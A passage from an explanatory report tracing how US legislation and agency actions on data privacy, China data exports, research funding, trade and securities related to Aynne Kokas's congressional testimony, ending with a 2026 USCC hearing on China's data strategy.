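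The executive branch also did some of what the RESTRICT Act proposed, using powers it had held since 2019. The Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and issued rules against Chinese technology in connected cars in January 2025.

### Privacy bills

Comprehensive privacy legislation came closest to passing in July 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. House leaders never brought it to the floor. Members disagreed over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, such as California's, and whether individuals should be able to sue. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in June 2024 when the same committee cancelled its scheduled vote on the bill.

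The UPHOLD Privacy Act also died in committee. It would have restricted the use of health data in advertising and banned sales of precise location data. The FTC has achieved a little of this case by case. In 2022 it sued the data company Kochava under its general power over unfair business practices. In May 2026 it finalised a settlement that stops Kochava from selling sensitive location data without consumers' consent, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment. The settlement binds only Kochava, so the FTC would need a separate case for each other company.

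Restricting data sales to China was politically easier than restricting data collection. The House passed PADFAA by 414 votes to 0. Its ban on sales to four hostile countries costs most American companies little, while a general privacy law would change the way many of them make money.

### Research, trade and securities

The Endless Frontier Act, a research funding bill that Kokas endorsed in 2021, became part of the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The law wrote into statute a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, and authorised large increases in the agency's budget. Congress did not fund most of those increases. In 2024 the foundation received about $9 billion of the $15.6 billion the law had authorised. The final law left out the trade bill that Wyden and Crapo were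 preparing when Kokas testified in 2021.

The United States has not joined the CPTPP, the successor to an agreement that President Trump abandoned in 2017. Kokas's request that it join was in tension with her request for new limits on data exports, because the agreement generally requires members to let data cross borders, with exceptions for legitimate public policy. Some Democrats came to see rules requiring open data flows as a gift to technology companies. A press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *At Hearing, Warren Calls Out Big Tech for Misleading Americans* (2024), praised the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, for resisting them. Tai had withdrawn American support for similar rules at the World Trade Organization in October 2023.

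The United States made more progress on co-operation with Europe. On 11 July 2023, Kokas asked the CECC to support common adequacy standards. The day before, the European Commission had found that American companies that join a voluntary privacy scheme protect European data adequately. The United States and the European Union had agreed on the outline in March 2022. The decision lets European data flow to the United States but does not set a joint standard for transfers to China.

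Two weeks after the CECC hearing, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted reporting rules on cybersecurity. Listed companies must disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material, and describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The rules do not include the requirement Kokas had asked for, that companies say where they store users' data.

The government moved in the opposite direction on two other requests. Kokas had told both the Senate and the CECC that too few Americans in business understood China's political system. In September 2025 the Education Department told universities that it would not pay the final year of its main grants for area studies centres and language fellowships. In 2021 she had suggested using the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials, more aggressively where access to the Chinese market was at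 stake. President Trump paused enforcement of that law in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it four months later under narrower guidelines.

Kokas's 2018 proposals on film had little success. Congress did not bar Chinese regulators from lobbying at American industry events or stop state-owned investors from buying into American media. In August 2018 it widened foreign investment reviews and gave the review committee more resources, but the focus was sensitive technology and personal data, not individual films. A December 2022 defence law barred the Pentagon from helping productions that let Beijing censor them. That idea came from a bill by Senator Ted Cruz.

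### What Kokas has said since

Kokas's press comments on the Miller Center's page are mainly about apps. When American users moved to the Chinese app RedNote in January 2025, expecting a TikTok ban, she told *Newsweek* that RedNote was subject to the same Chinese data security rules and algorithm export controls as TikTok. Her comment points to a weakness in the TikTok law, since a ban on one app doesn't cover the next one users move to.

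She also told the Czech broadcaster iRozhlas that the United States has hardly any rules on how algorithms may hold viewers' attention, while China has several layers of them. Her comments published there do not cover PADFAA or the Justice Department rule, the two measures closest to her proposals.

### Agreement and influence

Kokas probably deserves little credit for particular bills, because the ones she endorsed had already been drafted. Wyden published a draft of his data export bill a week before she endorsed it in front of him. She and Clete Willems, a trade lawyer on the same panel, both recommended the Endless Frontier Act, which had first appeared in 2020. In 2023, she recommended the RESTRICT Act just after Warner, one of its authors, had spoken about it, according to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress.

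The best sign of Kokas's influence in the 2021 record is Senator Wyden's response to one of her proposals. When he asked for two bold steps, she proposed changing how American stock exchanges let Chinese companies raise money, noting that Baidu had raised capital in the United States before its video service became a competitor to Netflix. Wyden said he was "particularly attracted to this idea of cutting off access to capital". But Michael Wessel had complained about American money flowing into Chinese companies only minutes earlier, according to the Senate Finance Committee's transcript. Congress had also passed a law in 2020 to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if inspectors could not check their audits, and it tightened the deadline in 2022 through a measure by Senator John Kennedy.

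The clearest official use of Kokas's evidence is in the International Trade Commission's two censorship reports, which cite her on film and investment. Her Senate testimony did not prompt that study, since the request letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2021) is dated 7 April, fifteen days before she appeared. The Justice Department's programme page cites intelligence assessments, two House committee reports and the TikTok rulings in support of its data rule, but does not mention her testimony.

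Kokas may have helped in a less traceable way, by giving members examples and terms to describe a problem they already wanted to address. Any expert witness could plausibly have this kind of influence, but a hearing transcript cannot confirm it.

### The debate in 2026

Several of her concerns came up again at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing on China's data strategy on 30 April 2026. Commissioner Chris Slevin welcomed the Justice Department rule and the FTC letters, but said the country was "documenting this problem more effectively than we are solving it". Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University still listed buying datasets from data vendors among China's methods, nearly two years after PADFAA took effect. Commissioner Leland Miller said Chinese scientists had legally used American genomic databases while China kept its own closed to foreigners, an imbalance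 much like the one Kokas had described to the CECC.

Joseph Lin, who runs the company Twenty, complained that the United States treats breaches, privacy and critical infrastructure as separate issues. Kokas had similarly criticized America's industry-by-industry laws, but Lin thought better compliance rules would not deter Beijing and asked Congress to support continuous offensive operations against Chinese hackers and their infrastructure. Lohn wanted location tracking for restricted AI chips and more money for the federal cybersecurity agency, which layoffs had left short of staff.
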